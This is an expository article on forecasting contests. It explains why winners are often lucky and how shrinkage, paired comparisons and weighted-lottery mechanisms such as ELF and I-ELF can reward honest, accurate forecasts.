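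The paradox therefore arises only when some entrants are very accurate. When Aldous shifted the range of errors up to start at 0.05, then 0.1, then 0.15, the more accurate contestants soon became more likely to win, although the best still won less often than one might guess. If even the best contestant is off by 0.15, the leading contestants disagree enough for some of them to be lucky, and larger errors hurt the others more than luck can help them.

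A forecaster who reports 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 is almost as likely to gain from the error as to lose from it, whereas a mistake in a sports tournament usually hurts the player who makes it.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that contestants err independently. Aldous concedes that people who judge the same evidence will tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the 99 rivals in the coin-toss example all made the same errors, the perfect forecaster would in effect face one rival and would win more than 80% of the time. In real contests, the perfect forecaster's chance of winning must lie somewhere between that figure and one in a million, depending on how similar the entrants' errors are.

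In *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020) ran an online contest with a proper score, in which 57 participants forecast all 64 matches. To see how much the final order owed to luck, they treated the winner's probabilities as the true ones and simulated the tournament 100,000 times with everyone's forecasts fixed. Although this assumption made the winner the best forecaster in the field, the winner came first in only 28% of the simulations. That is far above the 2% expected from a random draw, but it means that even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would usually have lost.

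The other estimate comes from *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014), which describes the entry that won Kaggle's first college basketball contest. A submission with exactly the right probabilities would have been about 50 times as likely to win as a randomly chosen submission. Since there were more than 400 submissions, its chance of winning was still only about one in eight.

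### How much of the top score is luck

Even when the winner is a good forecaster, the winning score exaggerates how good. To see by how much, write each entrant's average score per question, measured from the average of the field, as

lead = skill + luck

Skill is the lead over the field's average that an entrant would have after infinitely many questions of the same kind, and luck is the rest of the entrant's actual lead. The lead has to be measured from the field's average because, as Aldous and Bruss (2020) explain in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, a tournament can show who is more accurate than whom, but anyone's absolute accuracy is much harder to estimate when nobody knows how unpredictable the questions were.

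On average, the top-ranked forecaster has had better luck than an entrant picked at random, because high scores go disproportionately to people whose luck was good. This is the winner's curse, and it occurs even if no entrant does anything wrong and no score is biased.

Suppose skill and luck are independent and normally distributed across the field, with standard deviations τ and λ. The best estimate of skill is then a fixed fraction of the observed lead. That fraction is the covariance between skill and lead, which is τ², divided by the variance of the lead, which is τ² + λ²:

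estimated skill = lead × τ²/(τ² + λ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the average. The same formula applies to the winner, with no further correction for coming first, because it already estimates the likely skill of a forecaster with that score.

For example, suppose 100 people answer 100 questions, and their average scores per question vary with a standard deviation of 0.01 from skill and 0.02 from luck. The combined standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.02²), or about 0.022. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 0.056 above the field's average. Skill accounts for a fifth of the variance, so only about 0.011 of that lead comes from skill, and the winner's average score should fall by about 0.045 on fresh questions of equal difficulty. The most skilled entrant has a true lead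 of about 0.025, while the winner is, on average, about as skilled as the thirteenth-best entrant.

The table shows how this changes in longer contests with the same entrants. The variance of luck per question is inversely proportional to the number of questions.

| Questions | Spread of luck | Top lead | Part due to skill | Share kept on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 20% |
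| 400 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 80% |

More entrants have the opposite effect, because the luckiest person in a large group tends to be luckier than the luckiest in a small one. If 100 equally skilled people entered the 100-question contest, the top score would still be about 0.05 above the average through luck alone. A developer who submits many AI models to one leaderboard benefits in the same way, which a later section discusses.

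Decision analysts know a more general version of this problem. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave the effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof. Compare the option you chose with the option that is truly best:

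(chosen estimate − chosen value) ≥ (chosen estimate − best value) ≥ (best option's estimate − best value)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second holds because you chose the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because it is the error in a single unbiased estimate, so the disappointment on the left must average at least zero.

With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54 times. It is smaller if some options really are better than others. When three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 in this case, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

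The winner's curse is smaller when the options share errors, because shared errors move all the estimates together and do not affect which option is chosen. Likewise, in a contest, a surprising year that lowers everyone's score equally does not add to anyone's lead.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates with some scepticism and combining them with a prior estimate, as the shrinkage formula does. When everyone has answered the same questions and has the same spread of luck, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so the top scorer is still the best choice. It can change the ranking when some forecasters have answered more questions than others. In the field above, someone with a lead of 0.05 after 100 questions has an estimated skill of 0.010, while someone with a lead of 0.03 after 400 questions has an estimated skill of 0.015.

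Ben-Haim objects that the correction needs a prior distribution, which the decision maker has to get from somewhere. A contest organiser has more information about it than most decision makers, because the scores can be used to estimate it. One way is to split the questions at random into two halves and measure the correlation between entrants' scores on the two halves. In the 100-question example, that correlation would be only about 0.11. With 100 entrants, its standard error would be about 0.10, so a single contest of this size could not reliably show that entrants differed in skill. Records from several contests would give a better estimate.

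### Why an overconfident entrant can win without trying to

Suppose 50 people forecast 100 independent events that each have a probability of 0.7. Forty-nine of them report 0.7 every time. The other sincerely believes each probability is 0.8 and reports that. This entrant's expected total is one point lower than everyone else's, but they win if at least 76 of the events happen, because the fraction that happen is then closer to 0.8 than to 0.7. They have about an 11% chance of winning this way. The accurate entrants all tie and share their wins, so each has less than a 2% chance.

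The overconfident entrant is therefore about six times as likely to win as any one entrant who is right. When they don't win, they almost always come last. Their mistake gives them the same advantage that other entrants get by exaggerating on purpose.

An underconfident entrant who reported 0.6 would also win about 12% of the time. As in Aldous's simulations and the earlier example of one entrant against 99 honest ones, the advantage comes from differing from accurate forecasters who resemble one another. That advantage disappears if the rivals disagree with one another. If each of the 49 rivals were also off by 0.1, but in a random direction on each question, the entrant at 0.8 would have the same expected score and the same variation from luck as everyone else, and would win about 2% of the time.

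Overconfidence has an edge over underconfidence in short contests because the more likely outcome usually happens. An entrant who forecasts 0.8 against a crowd at 0.7 wins a one-question contest 70% of the time, while an entrant who forecasts 0.6 wins 30% of the time. With ten questions, the figures are 38% and 35%, and with 100 the difference disappears.

The edge is much larger when people judge forecasters by their boldest successes. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions.

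A simple model shows how strong this can be. Suppose the change in some economic figure is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to the true change plus noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variation in the signal is noise, so a forecaster with good judgment reports half the signal. Another forecaster overreacts and reports the whole signal, which raises the average squared error from 0.5 to 1.

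Suppose the change turns out to be 3, a very rare event. The forecaster who overreacts comes within half a unit of it 38% of the time, and the one with good judgment only 2% of the time. When the change is 0, they come that close 38% and 68% of the time, respectively. Someone who judged them only by who had foreseen the extreme change would nearly always pick the worse forecaster.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* supports the argument with two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the newspaper data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The experts who had a big success by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term.

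That result concerns fame won by one striking success. A total score also counts the misses, which lower bold forecasters' rankings over enough questions. Inácio and colleagues measured boldness in a World Cup forecasting contest by how far each participant's forecasts were from equal probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Those with the highest scores were typically less bold than the rest. They suggest that some of the worst performers may have been gambling to catch up, so their bold forecasts may not have reflected their real beliefs. Either way, gross overconfidence did not win that contest. Mild overconfidence is harder to rule out in a winner, because it reduces the expected score so little.

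### Telling skill from luck

Asking more questions reduces the role of luck, but slowly. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that if 200 people answer ten questions and the top three win prizes, the result may owe as much to luck as to skill, and it recommends much larger pools of questions. In the example above, raising the number of questions from 100 to 400 cuts the overconfident entrant's chance of winning from 11% to about 1%, which is lower than if every entrant were equally likely to win. Halving the spread that luck causes in average scores takes four times as many questions, or more if many of the outcomes share a cause.

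An organiser can learn more from the same questions by comparing two entrants question by question. Much of the luck affects both entrants' scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. Suppose two people report 0.7 and 0.8 on 100 events, each with a probability of 0.7. Their average scores have standard deviations of about 0.018 and 0.027. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of only 0.009, because both people do well when many of the events happen and badly when few do. If the scores were independent, it would be 0.033.

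MacKay gives a bound that does not require knowing the true probabilities. If two forecasters' reports typically differ by δ, measured as a root-mean-square distance, the difference between their average scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most

δ/√N

If two forecasters' reports differ by 0.1 on each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of the difference in their average scores is 0.01. A difference of more than 0.02, or two standard deviations, is then good evidence that one forecaster is better than the other.

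By this standard, few winners have shown skill. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002, and he concludes that he was probably lucky. On the same scale, the winner of the 2018 contest run by Inácio and colleagues led the runner-up by about 0.001. The top two entries both came from statistical models. Such models tend to agree, so their scores should differ less by chance than those of two typical forecasters, but the lead is still tiny for 64 matches.

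The two-standard-deviation rule suits a pair of forecasters chosen in advance, but it is too lenient for a pair chosen because their scores were so different. If 100 people were equally skilled and had independent luck, the first and the last would on average differ by about 3.5 standard deviations of a paired difference. To keep the chance of falsely claiming a skill difference in any pair below 5%, the simplest correction divides the 5% by the 4,950 possible pairs, which raises the required gap to about 4.4 standard deviations.

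With a suitable threshold, an organiser can publish a range of ranks for each entrant instead of a single place. In a field of 100, if four people are clearly better than an entrant and 60 are clearly worse, the entrant ranks between 5th and 40th. MacKay estimated that his tournament could place the top 15 to 20 forecasters only to within about three to five places either way. A table of these ranges shows when several people have an equal claim to first place, but it does not help an organiser who has only one prize to give.

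Ordinary confidence intervals around the winner's score do not solve the problem, because they don't account for how the winner was chosen. Mudd and four co-authors (2025) describe the same difficulty in online experiments, where companies test many changes and then use the same data to pick the best ones and to measure their effects. The measured effects are too large on average, and ordinary confidence intervals are invalid. Mudd and colleagues correct for this with a form of shrinkage that adapts to each experiment.

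The most convincing check is to test the leading entrants again on fresh questions. Luck in the first round does not carry over, so the second-round score of an entrant selected in the first is an unbiased measure of their skill. In the 100-entrant example, the ten highest scorers would lead the field by an average of about 0.039 in the first round and about 0.008 in the second. If the organiser then picks the best of the ten by their second-round scores, the winner's curse returns, but it is milder because the winner is chosen from ten entrants instead of 100. The organiser would do better to base the final choice on both rounds together and to shrink the combined score.

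### Evidence that skill persists

The best-known evidence that high scores need not be mostly luck comes from the Good Judgment Project, which each year moved its top performers into elite teams of superforecasters. If luck explained most high scores, these forecasters would have fallen back towards the average the next year. Mellers and colleagues, whom Aldous quotes, reported in 2015 that the superforecasters instead defied "regression toward the mean 2 years in a row" and stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many topics.

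Under the shrinkage formula, the share of a lead that survives on fresh questions equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from skill. If forecasters keep most of their lead, skill must account for more than half of the variance in their field, compared with only a fifth in the 100-question example. This is plausible for a project with hundreds of questions. However, the superforecasters had begun working with other strong forecasters by the time they faced the later questions, so some of their continued success may have come from their teams.

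Aldous thinks his results cast some doubt on the project's assumption that a good tournament performance is strong evidence of ability. He adds that the case for training forecasters, the main subject of the project's research, is stronger if selecting the top performers is less effective than it seems.

Scott Alexander's contest on the events of 2022 offers a separate test, because the superforecasters who entered had earned that title on earlier questions. The average forecast of 12 of them did much better than the average of the whole field. Averaging helps any group, so this does not show how well each of the 12 did alone. But averaging cannot explain why the smaller group did better than the larger one.

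Short records are much less informative. Inácio and colleagues tested a strategy of copying, before each match, whoever was leading at that point. It would have finished 40th in a table of 71 participants and artificial strategies. Averaging the top five forecasters did better, averaging the top 20 did better still, and averaging everyone did best of the four. Averaging itself explains part of this, but a leader who was really more skilled would have been worth following. Past results did help when they were used to weight people by how much their forecasts had so far improved the crowd average, and to drop those who had made it worse. That strategy came sixth.

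It is even harder to show that someone can keep finishing at the very top. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one method won gold medals in Kaggle's college basketball contests from 2019 to 2025 more often than an average participant would, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The persistence of skill is compatible with Aldous's paradox, because high scorers as a group can be well above average even if the winner is rarely the most skilled entrant. In the 100-entrant example, the average skill of the top ten is about 0.8 standard deviations above the field's. A contest much too short to identify the best individual can therefore still help an organiser choose a good team.

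## Contests decided by weighted lotteries

An organiser with only one prize can make honest reporting the best strategy for every entrant by drawing the winner in a lottery that gives better odds to entrants with better scores. Witkowski and colleagues proved that some randomness is unavoidable, then designed two contests of this kind.

### Why a deterministic contest fails

A contest is deterministic if the reports and the outcomes together fix the winner. The theorem is that no deterministic contest is strictly incentive compatible. To see why, suppose there is one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports are fixed. An entrant's report then has one of four consequences: they win whatever happens, they never win, they win only if the event happens, or they win only if it does not. Among any five different reports, at least two have the same consequence. An entrant who believes one of those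 two probabilities would do just as well by reporting the other, so honesty is not strictly better than every alternative.

Adding more questions does not help, because an entrant can choose from infinitely many reports but there are only finitely many sets of outcomes on which the entrant might win. Two questions have four possible lists of outcomes, which form 16 such sets. With ten questions, the number of sets has 309 digits but is still finite. Tossing a coin to settle ties doesn't help either, since it adds only a few more possible consequences.

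The argument depends on the number of possible outcomes being finite. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker result for deterministic contests. If the organiser scores reports against the true probabilities instead of the outcomes, honesty can be an entrant's best choice provided that everyone else is honest. The proof also needs assumptions about how beliefs vary around the true probabilities. Nobody observes those probabilities, so Srinivasan and colleagues propose estimating them from the other entrants' forecasts. They concede that the incentives in the resulting contest are hard to analyse directly.

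### A single lottery

To run a lottery, the organiser needs a chance of winning for each entrant. These chances can't be negative and must add up to 1. To keep entrants honest, each entrant's chance must also respond to their own report as a proper score would. The relative score comes close, but it adds up to zero across the entrants and is often negative. The Event Lotteries mechanism, or ELF, corrects this by starting all n entrants on equal chances:

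chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × relative score

The quadratic score lies between 0 and 1, so the relative score is never below −1 and the chance is never below zero. The relative scores add up to zero, so the chances add up to n × 1/n = 1. An entrant's report affects only their own score, so the honest report maximises their chance of winning, even if they suspect that a rival knows more. The organiser cannot make the lottery more sensitive by multiplying the relative score by more than 1/n, because an entrant who scored 0 when all the others scored 1 would then have a negative chance.

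The table uses the earlier example of a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 and whose rival reports 0.9. The last column shows the chance of winning when the higher score always wins.

| Report | ELF, if the event happens | ELF, if it does not | ELF, overall | Higher score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90.5% | 18.5% | 20% |
| 0.8 (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% | 80% |
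| 1 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 80% |

For example, if the event happens, the honest report scores 0.96 and the rival scores 0.99, so the forecaster's chance is ½ + ½ × (−0.03), or 48.5%. In general, misreporting by d lowers an entrant's overall chance by d²/n. Exaggerating to 0.95 therefore lowers the forecaster's overall chance by 1.1 percentage points, whereas the same exaggeration raised it by 60 points when the top score always won.

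The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it only weakly links winning to skill. If the forecaster is right that the probability is 0.8, the rival is off by 0.1, yet the better forecaster wins only 50.5% of the time. The link is even weaker in a large field. Among 100 entrants, someone whose expected score is 0.02 above the others' average has a 1.02% chance of winning. Since the relative score is at most 1, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. With 100 entrants, that limit is 2%, even for someone who puts all their probability on the right outcome while everyone else puts all theirs on the wrong one.

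The financial incentive to be careful is weak too. In a lottery for $10,000 among 100 entrants, each point of relative score is worth $100 on average, so someone who believes 0.8 but reports 0.7 loses an expected $1. A direct payment of $100 per point would give the same incentive, but the lottery has the advantage of letting the organiser advertise a $10,000 prize.

### Could another lottery do better?

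For one question and two entrants, Witkowski and colleagues prove that ELF is the best possible contest under mild conditions. The chances must vary smoothly with the reports, must not depend on who the entrants are, and must always favour the more accurate forecaster. Using the earlier result of Lambert and colleagues on relative scores, they show that strict incentive compatibility then forces each entrant's chance into the form

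½ + ½ × (own score − rival's score)

for some proper score between 0 and 1. If accuracy means squared distance from the true probability, this must be the quadratic score or a rescaled version of it, because any other score would sometimes favour the less accurate forecaster. The quadratic score already takes up the whole range from 0 to 1, so there is no room to magnify the differences. No honest contest that meets these conditions can therefore give the better forecaster in the example more than a 50.5% chance.

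The organiser can change how accuracy is measured by choosing a different score. If an event has a probability of 0.7, the quadratic score slightly favours a report of 0.51 over one of 0.9, while the spherical score, another bounded proper rule, favours 0.9.

However, the logarithmic score cannot be used in this way, because it has no lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions on smoothness and anonymity, no strictly incentive-compatible contest always gives the better odds to the forecaster with the higher expected logarithmic score. For example, suppose an event has a probability of 0.1, and two people report 0 and 0.2. Both are off by 0.1, so ELF with the quadratic score gives them equal chances of winning. Under the logarithmic score, the first person has an expected score of minus infinity and the second about −0.36. Any bounded score gives some such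 pair equal expected scores. An organiser could keep the logarithmic score by limiting reports to between 0.01 and 0.99, which bounds the score but prevents anyone from expressing a belief outside that range.

### One lottery for each question

The simplest way to extend ELF to many questions is to average each entrant's chances of winning over all the questions. This is equivalent to choosing one question at random and holding its lottery. Honest reporting stays strictly optimal, even if the questions are related, because each term in the average depends on only one of the entrant's reports.

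But asking more questions then doesn't help the organiser find the best forecaster. In an example from the 2018 version of Witkowski and colleagues' work, every event is a coin toss, and one forecaster always reports 0.5 while the other always reports 1. The forecaster who reports 0.5 wins with a probability of only 62.5%, whether there are ten questions or ten thousand. With more forecasters, the limit of 2/n still applies.

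Their second contest, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the entrant with the most points gets the prize, with ties broken at random. (The 2018 paper used the name ELF for this version.) In the coin-toss example, the better forecaster wins each point with probability 62.5%, so they win an 11-question contest 81% of the time and a 101-question contest more than 99% of the time.

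When the questions are unrelated, entrants do best by reporting honestly. An entrant's report on one question affects only that question's lottery. If a better report raises the entrant's chance of winning the point, it lowers the rivals' chances by the same total amount, divided equally among them. An extra point can never hurt the entrant, and it decides the contest whenever the race on the other questions is close enough. The entrant therefore wants the best possible chance of winning every point, which an honest report provides.

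The proof requires every entrant to have some chance of winning each lottery, so Witkowski and colleagues keep scores below 1 when there are several questions. Multiplying the quadratic score by 0.99 is enough. They do not expect the exception to matter in practice, because it arises only when an entrant is certain that they are perfectly right on a question and that everyone else is perfectly wrong.

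### How many questions it takes

Suppose the most accurate forecaster has an expected score at least Δ per question above everyone else's. Over m questions, they expect to lead each rival by at least

mΔ/(n − 1)

points. The luck in that lead grows only like √m, so with enough independent questions the lead almost certainly exceeds it. Witkowski and colleagues show that the probability of the best forecaster failing to win is at most

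2(n − 1) × exp(−mΔ²/(2(n − 1)²))

which approaches zero as m grows.

Picking the better forecaster reliably may take an enormous number of questions, however. Suppose again that one forecaster correctly reports 0.8 on every question while the only rival reports 0.9. The better forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning each point, so they need about 27,000 independent questions to have a 95% chance of winning the contest. About 170 questions would be enough if both reported honestly and the higher total score won, because that would remove the luck of the lotteries, which is far greater than the luck in the events themselves.

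Large fields make this worse. With 100 entrants, a best forecaster who leads by 0.1 per question, and a target of 95%, the formula above gives about 16 million questions. Frongillo and colleagues proved a tighter bound that lowers the number to about 440,000. Neither figure is a minimum, but a rough calculation that treats the points as normally distributed still gives nearly 200,000. In Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, each of the 442 entrants had to submit the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no forecasts, most of them for games that never took place.

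Frongillo and colleagues also show that better analysis cannot remove the difficulty. In their worst case, every event is certain to happen, one entrant always reports 1, and all the others always report 0. With 100 entrants and 100 questions, the perfect forecaster expects two points. Each of the others expects about one, but at least one of the 99 usually gets four or more by chance. The perfect forecaster therefore has less than a 10% chance of winning, though they would be certain to win on total score. The number of questions needed grows at least in proportion to n log n, and Frongillo and colleagues extend this lower bound to a broad class of truthful contests that award one point per question in independent lotteries. The next section covers designs that need fewer questions but allow small misreports.

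### Questions that share a cause

I-ELF relies on a condition called belief independence to encourage honest reports. Under this condition, learning the outcome of one question or rivals' reports on it would not change an entrant's beliefs about any other question. State results in a single election violate it because swing states tend to move in the same direction, as Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) observe in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*.

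In an extreme case, one party either wins all 51 elections, in the fifty states and the District of Columbia, or loses them all. A forecaster believes the party has an 80% chance of winning, and the only rival reports 0.9 everywhere. If the party loses, the rival scores badly on every question, and an honest forecaster has an 89% chance of winning the prize. If the party wins, the honest forecaster's chance is 42%. The two forecasters' scores are closer in that case, so a small improvement in score adds more to the chance of winning the prize. The forecaster therefore gains by reporting a probability somewhat above 0.8. If they report the same probability for every election, the best choice is about 0.84, which raises their overall chance from 51.0% to 51.9%.

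The gain is small because the lotteries are still noisy. With 10,001 perfectly correlated questions, the noise averages out, and whoever has the higher score almost always gets more points unless the scores are very close. The contest is then, in effect, a single question again, and the higher score wins. An honest forecaster wins only 20% of the time, while one who reports 1 on every question wins 67%.

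Real elections lie between this case and independence. Frongillo, Lladser and their co-authors report that Witkowski and colleagues have conjectured, but not proved, that entrants would remain approximately honest under mild correlation.

Correlation can also prevent the organiser from finding the best forecaster, even if everyone is honest. Suppose either all the events happen or none do, and one person reports 0.4 on every question while another reports 0.6. One of them is exactly right, but the organiser sees only a single outcome, repeated many times. The natural rule is to choose the higher report if the events happen and the lower one if they don't. This finds the better forecaster 60% of the time. No rule can guarantee more than that, which follows from Witkowski and colleagues' proof that no contest can always succeed.

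This can happen even when the outcomes are not identical. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, all the events share a hidden probability of either 1/4 or 3/4. With enough questions, I-ELF would almost certainly choose someone who reported 1/4 throughout, or 3/4 throughout, over the forecaster who correctly reported 1/2. An organiser can test for this problem by asking whether learning the answers to half of the questions would change a sensible person's forecasts for the rest.

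If the questions fall into independent groups, the organiser can combine the two designs. They can hold one lottery per group, using each entrant's average chance over the questions in it, and give the prize to whoever wins the most groups. For elections in unrelated countries, each country could form a group. Honesty is optimal within a group because averaging works however the questions are correlated, and across groups because the groups are independent. However, a contest with 500 questions in ten groups has only ten lotteries.

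Belief independence also fails if an entrant is unsure how skilled a rival is, because a good forecast by the rival on one question then suggests good forecasts on others. This failure is less serious, because an honest report is still best as long as the outcome of one question gives no clue about the outcomes of the others. The entrant then has no reason to care more about their score under one outcome than under the other.

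### Risk, rankings and hiring

In a lottery, unlike under direct payment by score, an entrant's attitude to risk does not affect what they should report, which Witkowski and colleagues describe as a bonus. When payment depends directly on the score, proper scoring rules guarantee honesty from people who care only about their average payment, but many people dislike risk. Suppose someone values money by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the last, and receives the quadratic score in dollars. If they believe 0.8, they do best to report about 0.74, which narrows the gap between the two possible payments. With a single prize, an entrant either wins it or does not, so cautious and reckless people alike want the highest chance of winning. Experimental economists had already used such lotteries to elicit beliefs from individuals, but Witkowski and colleagues believe they were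 the first to use them for competing forecasters.

I-ELF can also rank entrants by the number of lotteries they win. Honesty remains strictly optimal if every entrant prefers a higher place to a lower one, because winning another lottery can only move them up. But the ranking is not very informative when there are many entrants and few questions. If 100 equally good forecasters answer 100 questions, about 37 will win no lotteries and tie for last place.

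An employer who runs a contest to hire a forecaster wants accuracy on future questions. Witkowski and colleagues argue that I-ELF suits this purpose too, provided that past accuracy carries over, because it elicits honest reports in contests of any length and finds the best forecaster in long ones. It would be an odd way to recruit from a short contest, because the employer would have to ignore everyone's honest forecasts and scores, which are much better evidence of skill than the lottery results. If entrants expected the job to go to the top scorer, they would again have a reason to exaggerate.

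The same problem arises whenever an organiser draws the prize by lottery but also publishes a table of scores. Some entrants care more about their place in the table than about the money, so they forecast to improve their rank rather than their chance of winning the prize.

### Running such a contest

Both mechanisms are easy to run, and Witkowski and colleagues say a standard spreadsheet can handle even very large competitions. The organiser collects the reports, waits for the outcomes, computes each entrant's chances and makes the draws. Entrants may forecast later questions after seeing how earlier ones turned out. In I-ELF, the organiser must wait until all the reports are in before drawing any lottery, because an entrant who had already fallen too far behind to win would have no reason to be careful.

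The organiser also needs to check identities. Every entrant starts with a chance of about 1/n, so someone who enters under two names roughly doubles their chance without knowing anything about the events. False names also help under the highest-total-wins rule, but only if the entries differ.

Not every lottery solves the incentive problem. Witkowski and colleagues mention a market for rating instructors that drew its prize winners at random from participants near the top of the leaderboard. Participants still had a reason to take risks to reach that group. In a prediction market that uses play money, the organiser can instead make each trader's chance of the prize proportional to their final balance. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this idea with a study of company markets, including those at Google and Ford. Each trader's chance is their balance divided by the total. If no play money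 enters or leaves the market, that total is fixed, so dividing by it does not distort incentives in the way that dividing by total scores does, and traders want the highest expected balance.

There seems to be no record of a major forecasting contest using ELF or I-ELF. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition had used ELF or a later design by Frongillo and colleagues that also picks the winner partly at random.

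Srinivasan and colleagues add that organisers still strongly prefer to give the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score, and that one important reason is that the alternatives are random. They list honesty, determinism and the ability to find the best forecaster as the three properties of a good contest design.

The objection has some force. Luck already plays a large part in ordinary contests, where a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would often lose, but entrants can see that the loss came from how the events turned out. In a lottery, the organiser may have to tell the entrant with the best score that a random draw gave the prize to someone with a worse score. With 100 entrants and 100 questions, this would happen nearly every time.

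Organisers may also doubt that they have a problem to solve. Monroe and colleagues attribute the popularity of the highest-total-wins rule partly to the folklore about long contests. An organiser who believes that folklore would see only drawbacks in a lottery.

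## Softer selection, graded prizes and hidden standings

An organiser who tolerates small misreports can choose a winner more reliably than I-ELF does. Frongillo and colleagues propose a single draw at the end of the contest, in which an entrant's odds rise exponentially with their total score:

chance of winning = exp(η × own total) / sum of exp(η × total) over all entrants

The organiser chooses η, which sets how strongly the draw favours high scorers. If η is zero, everyone has the same chance, and if it is very large, the entrant with the highest total almost always wins. With η = 0.1, an entrant is about 1.1 times as likely to win as a rival one point behind, 2.7 times as likely as one 10 points behind, and 148 times as likely as one 50 points behind.

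Overtaking a rival by a tiny margin therefore barely raises a forecaster's chance of winning. Suppose the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 faces a rival who reports 0.9 on a single question. With η = 0.1, an honest report wins 50.02% of the time and a report of 0.91 wins 49.99%. If the higher score always won, those chances would be 20% and 80%.

### How close to honest

One question changes an entrant's total by at most one point, so it changes the exponent by at most η. An exponential curve is nearly straight over such a short range. For η = 0.1, the curve rises from 1 to 1.105, while a straight line would reach 1.1. The sum in the denominator also changes very little. The chance of winning is therefore almost linear in the score, so reporting honest probabilities is almost optimal.

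Frongillo and colleagues prove that if η is below 1/4, an entrant's best report on every question is within 4η of their belief, whatever their rivals report. The theorem assumes that entrants consider the events independent and do not learn from rivals' reports.

The bound applies to the report itself, which is more useful to the organiser than a limit on what an entrant can gain by lying. If the organiser draws a name at random 99% of the time and otherwise gives the prize to the highest total, nobody can raise their chance of winning by more than one percentage point by misreporting, but everyone still has the same reason to exaggerate.

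For the quadratic score, the bound of 4η is much looser than necessary. The two outcomes of a question can change the slope of an entrant's chance of winning by a factor of at most e^(2η), so the entrant shifts the odds they believe by at most the same factor. This keeps the report within η/2 of the belief, and usually closer. With η = 0.1, an entrant who believes 0.8 while all the rivals report 0.5 does best to report about 0.81 if they have little chance of winning, and about 0.79 if they are almost certain to win. The incentives to exaggerate when behind and hedge when ahead remain, but they are weak.

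The incentive to misreport also depends on whether the questions are independent. If 100 questions all have the same outcome, a report can move the total by 100 points instead of one, as if η were 100 times larger. With η = 0.1, the forecaster who believes 0.8 and faces a rival reporting 0.9 on all of them does best by reporting about 0.84.

### How many questions it takes

To choose someone whose accuracy is within ε of the best, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, Frongillo and colleagues show that it is enough to set η = ε/40 and ask

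200 × ln(2n/δ) / ε²

questions, where n is the number of entrants. For 100 entrants, ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, this is about 166,000 questions, against 440,000 for I-ELF. With 10,000 entrants the figures are about 258,000 and 68 million, because I-ELF's requirement grows slightly faster than n and the new one grows only with its logarithm.

No method can improve on that growth rate, even with access to everyone's true beliefs. To see why ε² appears, suppose one person always reports 1, another always reports 0, and every event has the same probability, either slightly above or slightly below one half. Choosing the better forecaster then means finding out which way a coin is biased, and the number of tosses this takes grows with the inverse square of the bias.

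Frongillo and colleagues conclude that self-interested entrants increase the number of questions needed only by a constant factor. That factor is large, however. If everyone were honest, choosing the entrant with the highest total score would need only about 1,500 questions for the same guarantee.

The number of questions needed is probably far below 166,000. That figure assumes η = 0.0025, which keeps misreports within 0.01 under the cautious bound. Under the tighter bound, η = 0.02 is small enough. With that value, if the best forecaster leads each of 99 rivals by a steady 0.1 points per question, they win 95% of the time after about 3,800 questions. A comparable estimate for I-ELF was nearly 200,000.

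In a contest of ordinary length, though, the draw is still close to a plain lottery. In the earlier example with 100 entrants and 100 questions, the top scorer finished about 5.6 points above the average. With η = 0.1, they would have a 1.7% chance of winning the prize, compared with 1% if every entrant had an equal chance.

### Dropping low scorers

Weak entrants reduce everyone else's chances even if each has very little chance of winning. Suppose five strong forecasters tie and 995 others finish 30 points behind. With η = 0.1, each weak entrant is a twentieth as likely to win as a strong one, but there are so many of them that one of the five strong forecasters wins only 9% of the time.

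Monroe and colleagues suggest dropping the low scorers before the lottery and using a larger η than Frongillo and colleagues recommend. Their theorem on evenly matched entrants offers some support for this, because less smoothing is needed when the contest is already uncertain. But they don't prove an honesty bound for the combined design, and dropping entrants creates a new threshold, which gives someone who expects to finish just below it a reason to gamble.

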